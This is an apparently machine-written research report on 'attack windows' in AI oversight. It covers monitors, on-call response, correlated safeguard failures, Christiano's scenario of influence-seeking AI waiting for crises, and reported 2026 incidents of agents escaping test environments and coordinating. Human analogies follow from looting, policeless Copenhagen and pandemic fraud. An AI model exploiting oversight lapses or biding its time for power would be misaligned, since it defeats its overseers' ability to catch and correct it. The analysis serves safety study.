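# Attack windows that open during correlated failures of AI oversight

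## What is an attack window in the oversight of AI?

AI oversight consists of the people, software and institutions that watch AI systems, judge what they do and can stop them. It has become harder with the spread of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An agent can run code and send requests to other computers for hours without anyone watching, so its operators rely on safeguards. These are the parts of oversight that can prevent, detect or stop harm, such as monitors, on-call engineers and access controls.

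An attack window is a period in which somebody or something could do harm before any working safeguard would detect and stop it. Any safeguard can fail, but one failure need not do damage if another safeguard backs it up. A window can open when several safeguards fail in the same period because of a power cut, a flood of alerts or a flaw they share. The window exists even if nobody attacks. Whether human or AI adversaries exploit such periods is a separate and harder question.

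### The layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. An overseer must be able to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Overseers without that control are given responsibility for harm they cannot prevent. The definition centres on people, but in this report AI oversight also includes software that acts without waiting for a person.

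Such software is the fastest layer. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* a new automated monitor that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks a flagged action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Other monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in what a model writes while it reasons, a technique called chain-of-thought monitoring.

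On-call staff back up the monitoring software. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI described this arrangement after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On-call staff had looked into an alert in June and let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

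Company decision-makers can halt whole lines of work. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments for roughly a month. OpenAI put its largest planned training run of a new model on hold after the July incident. Such decisions cost money and delay research, and the people who make them depend on what their staff notice and report.

Outside evaluators check the companies' own account of the risks. Early in 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise. Evaluators' access depends on the companies' consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims for METR in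 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access comparable to that of employees, as Singh (2026) notes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*.

Finally, regulators and other public authorities can compel companies to act. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the July incident. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this duty does not yet apply. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the July incident,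 because OpenAI used it only internally.

The layers of oversight work at different speeds. A monitor can block an action before it happens, an engineer may need half an hour to respond, and an evaluator or a regulator usually responds weeks later. Evaluators and regulators cannot close a window that lasts an afternoon, but they can influence whether a company has a monitor running and an engineer on duty when one opens.

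### When safeguards fail together

A correlated failure occurs when several safeguards fail in the same period more often than they would by chance. Engineers call it a common-cause failure if one shared cause produces it. Counting safeguards can therefore overstate how much protection they offer. For example, two monitors on the same power supply offer less protection than two that fail independently.

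*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an example that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company runs filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not work on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. A single setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received a record of what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

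Anthropic then used one of its models to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a common-cause failure with a long period of exposure but no known attacker. It also shows why such failures are hard to notice, because the same setting removed both the protection and the evidence that it was missing.

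### How long a window lasts

The same platforms had a second lapse, and its timing is better known. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026. Nobody took model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it.

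| Stage | Begins when | Ends when | The contractors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | a safeguard fails | somebody learns of the failure | several weeks |
| Response | somebody learns of the failure | people or software stop the exposed activity | within 90 minutes |
| Recovery | the exposed activity stops | the safeguard works again | flaw closed the same day |

Let a safeguard fail at time *t*₀, and let detection, response and recovery be complete at *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃. If the responders halt the exposed activity, the window lasts from *t*₀ to *t*₂, and recovery only determines when work can start again. If they let the activity continue during repairs, the window stays open until *t*₃. Either way, faster repairs would have shortened Anthropic's window very little in this case, because detection took up nearly all of the time.

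Detection can take even longer. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached outside systems without permission, and reported three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August staff came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

The table follows a single safeguard. When there are several, the window is the period when none of them would catch the harm in time. Suppose a monitor is down from Monday to Thursday and the engineers who would otherwise notice trouble are away from Wednesday to Friday. The window then runs from Wednesday to Thursday. Such overlaps are more frequent when failures are correlated. A safeguard can also leave a window while working as designed. If an engineer has 30 minutes to judge an alert, harm that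 takes ten minutes can happen before the engineer responds, unless software has already blocked the action.

### Three ways a window opens

An outside event can open an attack window. Gaube and colleagues mention power outages among the causes of complete breakdown in AI systems, and an outage may also cut off the people who oversee those systems. Storms, wars and supplier failures can open a window too. Usually no adversary chose the timing, so an attacker would have to notice the lapse and be ready to use it. The same is true of mistakes, such as the wrong setting at Anthropic.

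A surge of work can have the same effect even while every safeguard is nominally running. Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Some tasks contain flaws that let a model collect the reward by cheating, so the company reviews them automatically and sends doubtful ones to a human. By the spring of 2026, its teams were producing tasks faster than this system could vet them, and flawed tasks stayed in training. The backlog was one reason for the freeze in April, during which Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the task environments in use for problems that ranged from cheating to broken tasks.

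An adversary can also cause the lapse itself, as the contractors did when they obtained the key instead of waiting for a crisis. Such cases need to be treated separately as evidence. If thefts rise after a hurricane, which the thieves did not cause, an observer can learn something about how people respond to opportunity. If an attacker disables a monitor and then strikes, the lapse and the attack will coincide every time, so an observer can't learn from the coincidence whether attackers look out for lapses that others have caused.

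No public case yet shows the whole sequence, in which a crisis removes several safeguards, an adversary notices, and serious harm follows before anyone restores the safeguards. The July 2026 incident comes closer than most, since the agents did real damage. But OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on those evaluations, so no crisis had removed them. This inquiry therefore has to rely on partial cases like this one, analogies with crime, fraud and cyberattacks, and theory.

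### Christiano's argument about timing

The best-known theoretical argument comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their makers want. Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes how events might unfold if that effort fails. The argument is in the second half of the essay, which concerns AI systems that seek influence.

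1. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because good performance is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.
2. Once they exist, they are hard to remove. If overseers favour systems that seem well behaved, they reward seeming well behaved. And if the overseers are themselves AI systems, the same pressures act on them.
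3. For a time these systems behave well, since usefulness brings them influence. Some fail visibly, and people correct the small failures. Success at this may mean that no medium-sized failure ever comes as a warning.
4. Society depends on automation more and more, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, which Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued cooperation.

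Christiano wrote that "an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably occur during some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He reasoned that such a period would be the first moment at which recovery was impossible, and that it would also supply the shocks that start the collapse. A few automated systems would go wrong in response to a local shock and make it larger. The larger disturbance would push other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and they would fail too.

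Invented numbers can illustrate the first reason. Suppose society's margin for recovery starts at 10 points and shrinks by 1 point a year, and any crisis removes 3 more points while it lasts. Without a crisis, the margin reaches zero after ten years, but a crisis can bring it to zero from the seventh year on. If brief crises strike at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in those three years is about 78 per cent. If the margin instead shrinks by 3 points a year, the vulnerable period lasts only one year and the chance drops to about 39 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest when dependence on AI grows slowly compared with the frequency of crises. Christiano likewise set the story in a world of fairly gradual progress, and expected very fast progress to look more like the familiar picture of one powerful system surprising its creators.

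Readers raised several objections in the discussion that followed. One questioned the incentives in the fourth step, arguing that the most influential systems should police one another because they also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. This reader said that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make such a day likely, because the leaders have no strong means of coordinating. Another reader answered that many military commanders seized power for themselves in China's warlord era without much coordination, and that AI systems might also act because they expect humans to take their influence back. The first reader replied that the outcome depends on whether the systems that would benefit can act together against those that oppose them, which seemed difficult if each has about the power of a company and fairly easy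 if each has the power of a country.

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents found ways to share discoveries and divide up work, although the company had meant to keep them apart. This is limited evidence that coordination may be easier than the objection assumes. But the agents were mostly copies of one model working on similar tasks, and rival systems with different owners would have less reason to cooperate.

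Another complaint was that the essay does not specify what the failing systems do, or what would make a shock too severe for society to recover from. The reader who raised this asked whether AI would have to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and came away less confident in the scenario. Others doubted that the systems would all wait for the right moment, because each would have a reason to move before its competitors, and an early, clumsy attempt would alert people to the danger. A further reply was that companies and officials have always sought influence and that societies usually keep them in check. Christiano himself expected people to solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and meant the essay to describe what would happen if they did not.

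These objections are strongest against the idea that AI systems bide their time. They are weaker against the more modest claim that a crisis weakens many protections at once, which doesn't require AI systems to have hidden motives. Christiano's essay also expects people to make the collapse worse, out of fear and because the incentives that normally govern their conduct break down. That part of the argument concerns human behaviour, so it can be checked against past disasters.

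## Do people break more rules when disasters strike or enforcers withdraw?

Christiano expected frightened people to make a collapse worse. Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that survivors help one another, and that reported crime often falls. Criminologists reply that burglary rises in some places, especially those that were poor before the disaster and have lost the people who normally keep watch. Enforcers disappear less often, but those cases more closely resemble a failure of oversight. In the best documented case, Copenhagen lost its police in September 1944, and two months later the robbery rate was about ten times that of the year before.

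### The dispute over looting

The sociological work began in the Cold War, when American officials feared that civilians would panic under attack. Field researchers found little panic. In 1961 Charles Fritz described a "therapeutic community" that forms after a disaster, in which people drop their quarrels and concentrate on survival and repair. According to Van Brown (2026), in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, later researchers argued that this happens because the threat comes from outside and everyone can identify it, people agree on what needs doing first, and differences of status matter less for a while.

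Quarantelli's *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (1994) summarises fieldwork since the Second World War and reports that looting is rare in a typical disaster in a developed Western country, and often does not occur at all. The few thieves usually come from outside the community and take things of little value. Some have belonged to the security forces sent in to prevent looting. Rioters, by contrast, loot openly in their own neighbourhoods with their neighbours' support. Ordinary crime falls overall during the emergency, and surveys of residents give no sign that the drop is due to police missing crimes.

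Stories of looting after disasters are far more common than looting itself. Quarantelli reported that 70 to 90 per cent of people in a stricken area typically hear such stories. *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* (2024), a review of the research, reports that after tornadoes hit Arkansas in 1952, 58 per cent of residents in the damaged areas had heard of looting, but only 9 per cent thought that they might have lost property to it. *Disaster mythology* found that press reports of looting in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were mainly repeated second-hand accounts. These stories also do harm, because they lead officials to divert police to guard property and some residents to refuse to evacuate. Still, 9 per cent is not negligible, and second-hand accounts can be true.

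The criminologists Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper, who have argued the opposing case most forcefully, use burglary as a stand-in for looting, which few American states treat as a separate crime. In *School Kids and Oil Rigs* (2010), they compared burglary rates in New Orleans in the month before and the month after Katrina with rates in the same periods around the hurricanes of 1947 and 1965. Rates were significantly higher around Katrina, both before and after the storm. The higher rate beforehand complicates the comparison, because a city with more burglary before a hurricane will also have more after it, even if the hurricane adds none. Quarantelli made the same point about communities where theft is common and carries little stigma.

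Frailing and Harper (2017), in *Property Crime in Disaster*, widened the comparison to several disasters and concluded that burglary increases in certain circumstances, including poor social and economic conditions beforehand and a lack of guardianship afterwards. Guardianship means the presence of someone or something able to prevent an offence, whether formal, like a police patrol, or informal, like a neighbour who is at home.

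Statistical studies of many disasters disagree as well. A 2009 study of Florida counties by Zahran and colleagues found less reported property and violent crime after disasters but more reported domestic violence. *Longitudinal and Geographic Analysis of the Relationship Between Natural Disasters and Crime* (Prelog, 2012) used 14 years of county data from across the continental United States, covering 11 categories of crime and 12 types of disaster. Larger disasters generally went with higher crime rates, though not for every offence. However, county crime rates combine the days of the emergency with the months of recovery, and Quarantelli's claim concerns only the emergency. He accepted that false damage claims and other fraud can be widespread once recovery begins. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, and the open question is how the places where theft rises differ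 from those where it doesn't.

### Offenders, targets and guardians

Criminologists often start from routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. A theft or an assault needs a motivated offender and a suitable target in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. Crime can therefore rise without any change in how many people are willing to commit it. If residents spend more time away from home, for example, burglars find more empty houses.

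A disaster can change each of these elements in either direction. A flood that empties a street leaves houses full of goods unguarded, but it may also drive out the burglars and block the roads they would use. An earthquake that forces families to camp outside their homes can leave more people watching the street than on an ordinary working day. As Prelog notes, the theory allows for more crime or less, depending on how the disaster changes opportunities and controls. This flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers can explain almost any result after the event unless they measure guardianship separately.

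The theory also assumes that offenders have a motive without explaining it. Van Brown uses strain theory, which attributes crime to the gap between what people want and what they can get lawfully, and to anger at unjust treatment. New York's blackouts of 1965, 1977 and 2003 provide a rough test, because widespread crime followed only the one in 1977. Van Brown compares that blackout with Hurricane Katrina and points to conditions that preceded both, such as unemployment, crime and poor relations between residents and police.

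Van Brown chose two disasters in which crime occurred, so the comparison can show what the two cities had in common, but not how many equally strained cities stayed calm. Van Brown concedes that the argument is "not airtight", because some offenders simply take an opportunity.

### Need and opportunity in Chile and St. Croix

The earthquake that struck Chile on 27 February 2010 allowed a better test because its force varied widely from place to place. In *Consumption insurance vs. criminal know how*, Sepúlveda and Ormeño (2011) gathered data on 197 municipalities, some near the epicentre and others where the shaking was weak. They asked each mayor's office whether anyone had looted a supermarket in the week after the earthquake, and used reports to the national police to measure non-residential burglary.

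Looters struck supermarkets in 9 per cent of the municipalities, generally in crowds and in broad daylight. In the statistical model, each additional percentage point in the poverty rate raised the probability of supermarket looting by 0.6 percentage points. Each additional point in the share of homes with minor damage raised it by 2.7 points, although that estimate was only marginally significant. Where the state bank's branches had closed, the probability was 41 points higher. The researchers thought this effect extremely large and suspected that it also reflected power cuts, for which they had no data. A municipality's earlier burglary rate made no difference.

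The earthquake hit the day before most workers were paid. With banks shut and newspapers reporting steep price rises, many households had little cash and few places to spend it. Sepúlveda and Ormeño therefore think that normally law-abiding people looted the supermarkets because they could not get food and other necessities in the usual way.

Burglary outside homes, which includes supermarket looting, followed a different pattern. It rose 35 per cent above the previous year's weekly average, and neither poverty nor earthquake damage explained where it rose. The best predictor was a municipality's level of burglary in 2009. This looks like the work of people who already knew how to break into buildings and now ran less risk, but the study cannot show that directly because it had no figures on the size of local police forces. Its comparison with a yearly average also does not account for seasonal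 variation. Municipalities with more community organisations had more burglary, which fits badly with the idea that close-knit communities protect themselves.

The distinction matters for prevention. Frailing and Harper recount that after a tropical storm in Darwin, Australia, supermarkets gave their goods away for nearly a month. There were very few reports of hoarding, and the government later reimbursed the owners. Free food removes much of the reason to loot a supermarket, but it would hardly deter someone who breaks into a warehouse for electronics.

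Even Quarantelli accepted that mass looting took place on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, after Hurricane Hugo destroyed more than 90 per cent of the island's homes and infrastructure in 1989. Researchers surveyed every business in the main shopping centres and found that looting had been massive. *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* lists the usual explanations: the scale of the destruction, ineffective officials, a corrupt police force, and high crime and inequality before the storm. Hugo hit many other places from the Caribbean to North Carolina without causing significant looting, so the hurricane alone cannot explain what happened on St. Croix. Because all these conditions were present there together, we cannot tell from this one case which of them mattered most.

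### What the records miss

A disaster also damages the records that could settle such arguments. In New Orleans, emergency operators left their phones when water rose around their building, so victims could not report crimes in the usual way. Police busy with rescues have little time to investigate a break-in and may record it as ordinary theft. A shopkeeper may write off stolen stock as storm damage. Residents who salvage their own belongings can look like looters. Calculating a crime rate also requires a population figure, and after an evacuation nobody knows exactly how many people remain.

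These errors push in different directions, so a fall in reported crime is hard to interpret. After the earthquake and tsunami of 2011, crime in the worst-hit areas of Japan fell by 18.2 per cent from the previous year, while the national rate fell by 6.6 per cent. This comparison helps to rule out a general trend and supports the sociologists, but some of the extra decline may have come from missing reports or from residents who had left. The failure of Anthropic's biological filters raised the same difficulty, because one setting had switched off both the protection and the log.

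Murder is harder to overlook than theft, but the murder figures for New Orleans do not clearly support either side. The rate dropped immediately after Katrina, rose for six months and returned to its earlier level after July 2006. For other crimes, researchers need sources that do not depend on the police, such as the insurers and hospitals that a prosecutor in wartime Copenhagen consulted.

### Copenhagen without police

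On 19 September 1944 the German occupiers dissolved the Danish police, whom they regarded as a potential military threat, according to Nationalmuseet, Denmark's national museum. They deported about 2,000 officers, and most of the others lived more or less in hiding. *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven months without police"; Trolle, 1945) describes the consequences from inside the prosecutor's office. The courts and prisons went on working and no storm had wrecked the city, so the case isolates the loss of enforcers better than any hurricane does. Ordinary thieves had played no part in removing the police, so their response is evidence of how people react to a lapse in enforcement that they did not cause.

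| Measure | With police | Without police |
|---|---|---|
| Daily claims to insurers | 1943 level | three times as many, falling to about twice as many within three to four weeks |
| Value of claims, compared with premiums | 35–50 per cent | three to six times the premiums |
| Reported robberies | 116 in all of 1943 | about 100 in November 1944 alone |
| Reports of lost ration coupons | level before 19 September | six times as many |

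The thieves soon lost their caution. Burglars stole two typewriters from one businessman and came back the next night for two more. Trolle could only advise him to hire someone to prevent a third burglary.

Some of the insurance claims were for invented burglaries. The robbery count covers only reports to the prosecutor's office and a new municipal watch, not those made at the German-held police headquarters, so it is probably too low. War and occupation had also pushed robbery up long before the police disappeared, from 10 reported cases in Copenhagen in 1939 to 116 in 1943. Armed men in German service committed some of the later robberies, and other robbers claimed to be acting for the resistance. But these pressures had built up over years, while insurance claims tripled almost as soon as the police were gone.

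Ration coupons give the cleanest evidence of how the change worked. A family that lost its coupons could replace them, but normally had to pay a fine of about their black-market value, so selling coupons and reporting them lost brought no profit. Without police, the authorities could no longer impose or collect the fine, and reports of lost coupons rose sixfold. The authorities then began enforcing the fines without police. Prosecutors drew up the charges, the courts set the fines, and the office that issued coupons withheld replacements until the family had paid.

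People also became less likely to follow other rules that had depended on a penalty. Civil-defence staff in the fire service began to neglect their duties when nobody could fine them. By the end of October, about 150 people ordered to attend treatment for venereal disease were staying away. Traffic offences and other minor, visible breaches increased much less, because passers-by stepped in to stop them.

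Citizens also caught thieves themselves, and beat some of them or drenched them with water. From 25 October the unarmed municipal watch patrolled the city. It started with about 30 people on duty at a time and grew to around a thousand. It made some 3,300 arrests, about as many as the police normally made in half a year. Robberies kept rising anyway, from about 40 in the first half of November to 60 in the second. The watch could seize people in the act, but it did not investigate crimes. The prosecutors received about 20,000 reports over the whole period and replied to most of them, on a printed form, that they could do nothing for the time being.

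The courts meanwhile imposed much harsher sentences than usual, with limited effect. Trolle concluded that a good chance of being caught deters offenders more than a severe punishment they are unlikely to face. Evidence from one city in wartime cannot prove this, and the earlier chance of being caught was already low, since the police had solved only 13 of the hundred or so robberies reported in 1943. If Trolle was right, even a modest risk of being caught had held many people back, perhaps because robbers could not know which cases the police would solve.

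Robberies later fell from their peak but remained far above normal in March and April 1945. Trolle thought that the worst offenders acted first, that others joined in when they saw robbers succeed, and that the novelty wore off after some months. This is one observer's interpretation, but it suggests that a lapse in enforcement mainly benefits those who are ready to act, unless it lasts long enough for others to notice and copy them.

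The courts had survived the German action, but they could not work properly without the police. In November a man and his wife were murdered on the evening after prosecutors had decided to rely on his statement in a robbery case. Trolle thought the killers most likely wanted to silence him. The prosecutors could not protect other witnesses, and in April they postponed a jury trial after armed men threatened the main witness.

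### Strikes and regulatory pauses

Police strikes remove enforcers for shorter periods, though they often come with other unrest. When Montreal's police walked out for a day in October 1969, robbers raided banks and crowds looted shops in the city centre. Much of the disorder came from a violent protest by taxi drivers against a company that held exclusive rights at the airport. The strike left the city unable to contain an existing conflict, so the episode is weaker evidence of how people behave when the police are absent but the streets are calm.

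A regulator can also reduce enforcement while it continues to operate. In March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it did not expect to seek penalties from companies that missed routine pollution monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic. It ended the policy at the end of August. Companies still had to obey pollution limits, but the agency had relaxed some of the duties that help it check whether they do. A missing report might mean that staff were ill, or that a company had something to hide. Independent air monitors can fill part of the gap, but lockdowns changed traffic and industrial output in the same months, so a change in pollution could have come from either the lockdowns or the policy.

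### Which offences rise, and where

The evidence of an increase is strongest for theft and weaker for violence between strangers. Quarantelli found no surge of murders during the typical emergency. In Copenhagen, rumours spread of attacks on women at night, so Trolle asked the hospitals for weekly figures. The hospitals admitted very few victims of sexual violence throughout the seven months. Hardly anyone reported sexual offences to the prosecutors either, but Trolle doubted that these crimes had become rarer. Insurers required theft victims to file a report, while victims of sexual offences had little to gain from filing one.

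Domestic violence may rise after disasters even when street crime falls. Van Brown cites 50 per cent increases in requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and in calls for service after Hurricane Andrew. Part of the change could reflect greater willingness to seek help. But helpful neighbours are also poor guardians against abuse they cannot see, and the Florida counties had less street crime but more reports of domestic violence.

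Physical destruction by itself is a poor predictor of rule-breaking. Burglary is most likely to rise where burglars were already active and where both police and neighbours have gone. Poverty better predicts looting of necessities, particularly if shops and banks have closed. Cheating on rules increases when a penalty was the main thing that made cheating unprofitable, as with the ration coupons.

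These findings concern people, and an AI agent may not respond to the risk of punishment as a burglar does. For human adversaries of AI oversight, such as a dishonest contractor, the findings suggest that a company should consider who already has the motive and skill to attack before it considers how severe the crisis is. Copenhagen's experience also gives a reason to protect logs and the capacity to investigate, even when monitors have failed and nobody can stop an offence as it happens, because people who expect to be identified later have less reason to use an attack window.

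## Why does fraud grow when emergency money is paid out?

Governments that pay out emergency money often weaken their defences against fraud on purpose, because people need help before officials can check every claim. People can then claim more money with less proof, claims arrive faster than staff can review them, and investigators reach the false ones only after the money has gone. The fullest record comes from US relief during the COVID-19 pandemic, with estimates of fraud in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

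### How the checks gave way

By the third week of April 2020, 26.5 million American workers had filed for unemployment benefits. Congress created new unemployment programmes for the states to run and gave two large loan programmes to the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) offered forgivable loans through private lenders, while the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan programme (EIDL) lent money directly.

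The PPP paid out about $343 billion in its first 14 days, more than two-fifths of its eventual lending. That figure comes from the *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026), Senate testimony by the director of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of federal inspectors general. To pay so quickly, the SBA skipped some of its usual checks. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) acknowledges that the agency did not check applicants against Do Not Pay, a Treasury system for identifying people and firms that may be ineligible for federal money. More than 57,000 loans, worth $3.6 billion, went to recipients listed there. Congress had also barred the agency from checking applications against tax records. Several programmes relied on self-certification, in which applicants vouch for their own identity or eligibility.

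Private lenders had little reason to screen applications more strictly. They earned about $46 billion in fees from the Paycheck Protection Program, and the government took the loss if a loan wasn't repaid, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. By comparison, Congress gave the Small Business Administration only $1.5 billion to administer its relief programmes. One lender, now bankrupt, later settled allegations that it had cut steps from its reviews so that it could process more applications and collect more fees.

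Reports of fraud overwhelmed the investigators too. Before March 2020, the SBA's inspector general, the agency's independent watchdog, received fewer than 1,000 complaints a year. In the early months of the pandemic, it received 6,000 a week, about 300 times the old rate, so even when somebody noticed a suspicious loan, the report joined a long queue.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains applicants' behaviour in *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) with the "fraud triangle". In this model, by the criminologist Donald Cressey, fraud becomes more likely when people have an opportunity, feel under pressure and can justify the act to themselves. The emergency created motives as well as opportunities, whereas routine activity theory takes motives for granted. People had lost their wages, and some may have felt they had nothing left to lose. More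 people had a reason to try as word spread that the programmes were easy to defraud. Organised groups and career criminals took part, but so did many people with no apparent link to either.

### Why the estimates differ

Fraudsters hide their activity, so nobody knows exactly how much they took. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of unemployment insurance between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits. GAO matched a sample of payments with other federal records and projected the results onto the whole. The Labor Department, which oversees the state programmes, objected that this method probably overstated the fraud. GAO replied that it had used several data sources and a 95 per cent confidence interval. That interval accounts for chance in the sampling but not for mistakes about which payments were fraudulent,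 so the dispute is about how well the auditors could recognise fraud.

In June 2023, the SBA's inspector general reported that the agency had paid out about $200 billion in potentially fraudulent business loans through PPP and EIDL. The SBA's own estimate, published the same day, was $36 billion, even though it also covered two smaller programmes.

Most of the gap comes from different standards of proof. The inspector general counted loans that showed signs of possible fraud. SBA compares such signs to the beep of an airport metal detector, which is often a false alarm. The agency's screening had flagged more than $400 billion in applications and payments. Staff then cleared many of these flags in 3.4 million reviews, and the agency used the results to project what the remaining reviews would find. Its $36 billion estimate covers only what reviewers considered, or would probably consider,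 likely fraud.

| Programmes | Amount | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | $100–135 billion | fraud projected from a sample | GAO |
| Unemployment insurance | $5.3 billion | fraudulent overpayments identified by May 2023 | the states |
| PPP and EIDL | $200 billion | loans with signs of fraud | SBA's inspector general |
| PPP, EIDL and two smaller programmes | $36 billion | likely fraud after staff review | SBA |

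Both loan figures have weaknesses. Automated flags catch honest applicants with untidy records, while a reviewer may clear a false application if the forgeries are good enough. The SBA was also judging its own loans, under an administration that blamed the weak controls on its predecessor. The true amount probably lies between the two figures. In 2026 the agency was still using numbers at both ends of the range. It referred more than $200 billion in suspected loan fraud to the tax authorities, according to the Moorefield Examiner's *SBA Referral Leads IRS to Investigate Tax Liabilities* (2026). The 870,000 borrowers it suspended accounted for $39 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eastern District of Texas joins DOJ Fraud Division, SBA, and SBA OIG* (2026).

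### Suspicious loans after the rush

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched data on all 11.5 million PPP loans for four warning signs:

- The business did not appear in official registers.
- Several loans went to the same home address.
- The pay per employee that the loan implied was far above the local norm for the industry.
- The borrower had given a very different number of jobs to another relief programme.

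None of these warning signs proves fraud, so the researchers tested them against seven further measures. Borrowers with warning signs, for instance, were more likely to have a criminal record. The researchers also found 938 loans for miscellaneous crop farming in downtown Chicago, each for $20,000.

Griffin (2022) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* that the four signs identified 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion. A looser definition raised the total to $117.3 billion. The inspector general's figure for the PPP alone was also about $64 billion. The match is encouraging, but both figures count suspicious loans, so they could share the same errors.

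FinTech lenders, which lend mainly online, made less than 5 per cent of PPP loans in the first round and more than 80 per cent by May 2021. Over the same period, the share of their loans that were suspicious quadrupled, reaching 25 per cent in the last month. The rate rose even as the panic eased, which suggests that haste was not the main cause. Lenders with poor records in the early rounds lent more, and their records got worse. Lending online was not the problem in itself, since Square and Intuit, online lenders that already knew many of their customers, had some of the lowest rates.

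SBA, by contrast, reports that 86 per cent of the fraud began in the first nine months of the pandemic. The two findings are compatible, because the agency counted dollars across four programmes and most of the money went out in 2020, whereas Griffin and colleagues measured how common suspicious loans were in one programme. They still raise doubts about how well the agency's fixes worked, because the share of online lenders' loans that were suspicious peaked in spring 2021, even though the agency put every PPP loan through automated checks before payment that year.

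### Hurricane Katrina and the timing of fraud

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had faced similar problems after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. It gave out early aid quickly through a telephone registration system that failed to keep out false claims. *Fraud in disaster* (Aguirre and Lane, 2019) repeats an estimate that FEMA lost $6 billion to crime, mostly through this system. The estimate is hard to believe, since the same article puts all direct payments to Katrina victims at little more than $6 billion. But the fraud was certainly extensive. A federal task force charged more than 1,400 people with crimes after hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and auditors kept criticising FEMA's defences against fraud.

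FEMA had learned from its losses, and by 2009 it was checking applicants' identities and addresses before approving aid. Federal News Network's *Twenty years, four agencies, one unanswered question* (2026) points out that the PPP still opened in 2020 without a comparable review, so another agency repeated FEMA's mistake in a different kind of emergency.

Aguirre and Lane also studied when disaster crime occurs, using 275 Justice Department cases from the hurricanes and the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They found that costlier crimes, the kind usually called white-collar, became more likely as time passed. Cases from the first two years were fewer and tended to involve less money. This pattern is plausible because repair contracts and insurance claims come after the first emergency payments.

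The evidence for it is weak, however. Aguirre and Lane used arrest dates because they did not know when the crimes took place. An elaborate fraud usually takes longer to uncover than a simple one, so it would appear later in their data even if both happened on the same day. The sample was not random, and the link between cost and timing was small compared with other factors, such as whether FEMA was the victim. The PPP data are better evidence that fraud can grow after the first rush, because they record when lenders made each loan.

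### Could the government have checked more without paying too late?

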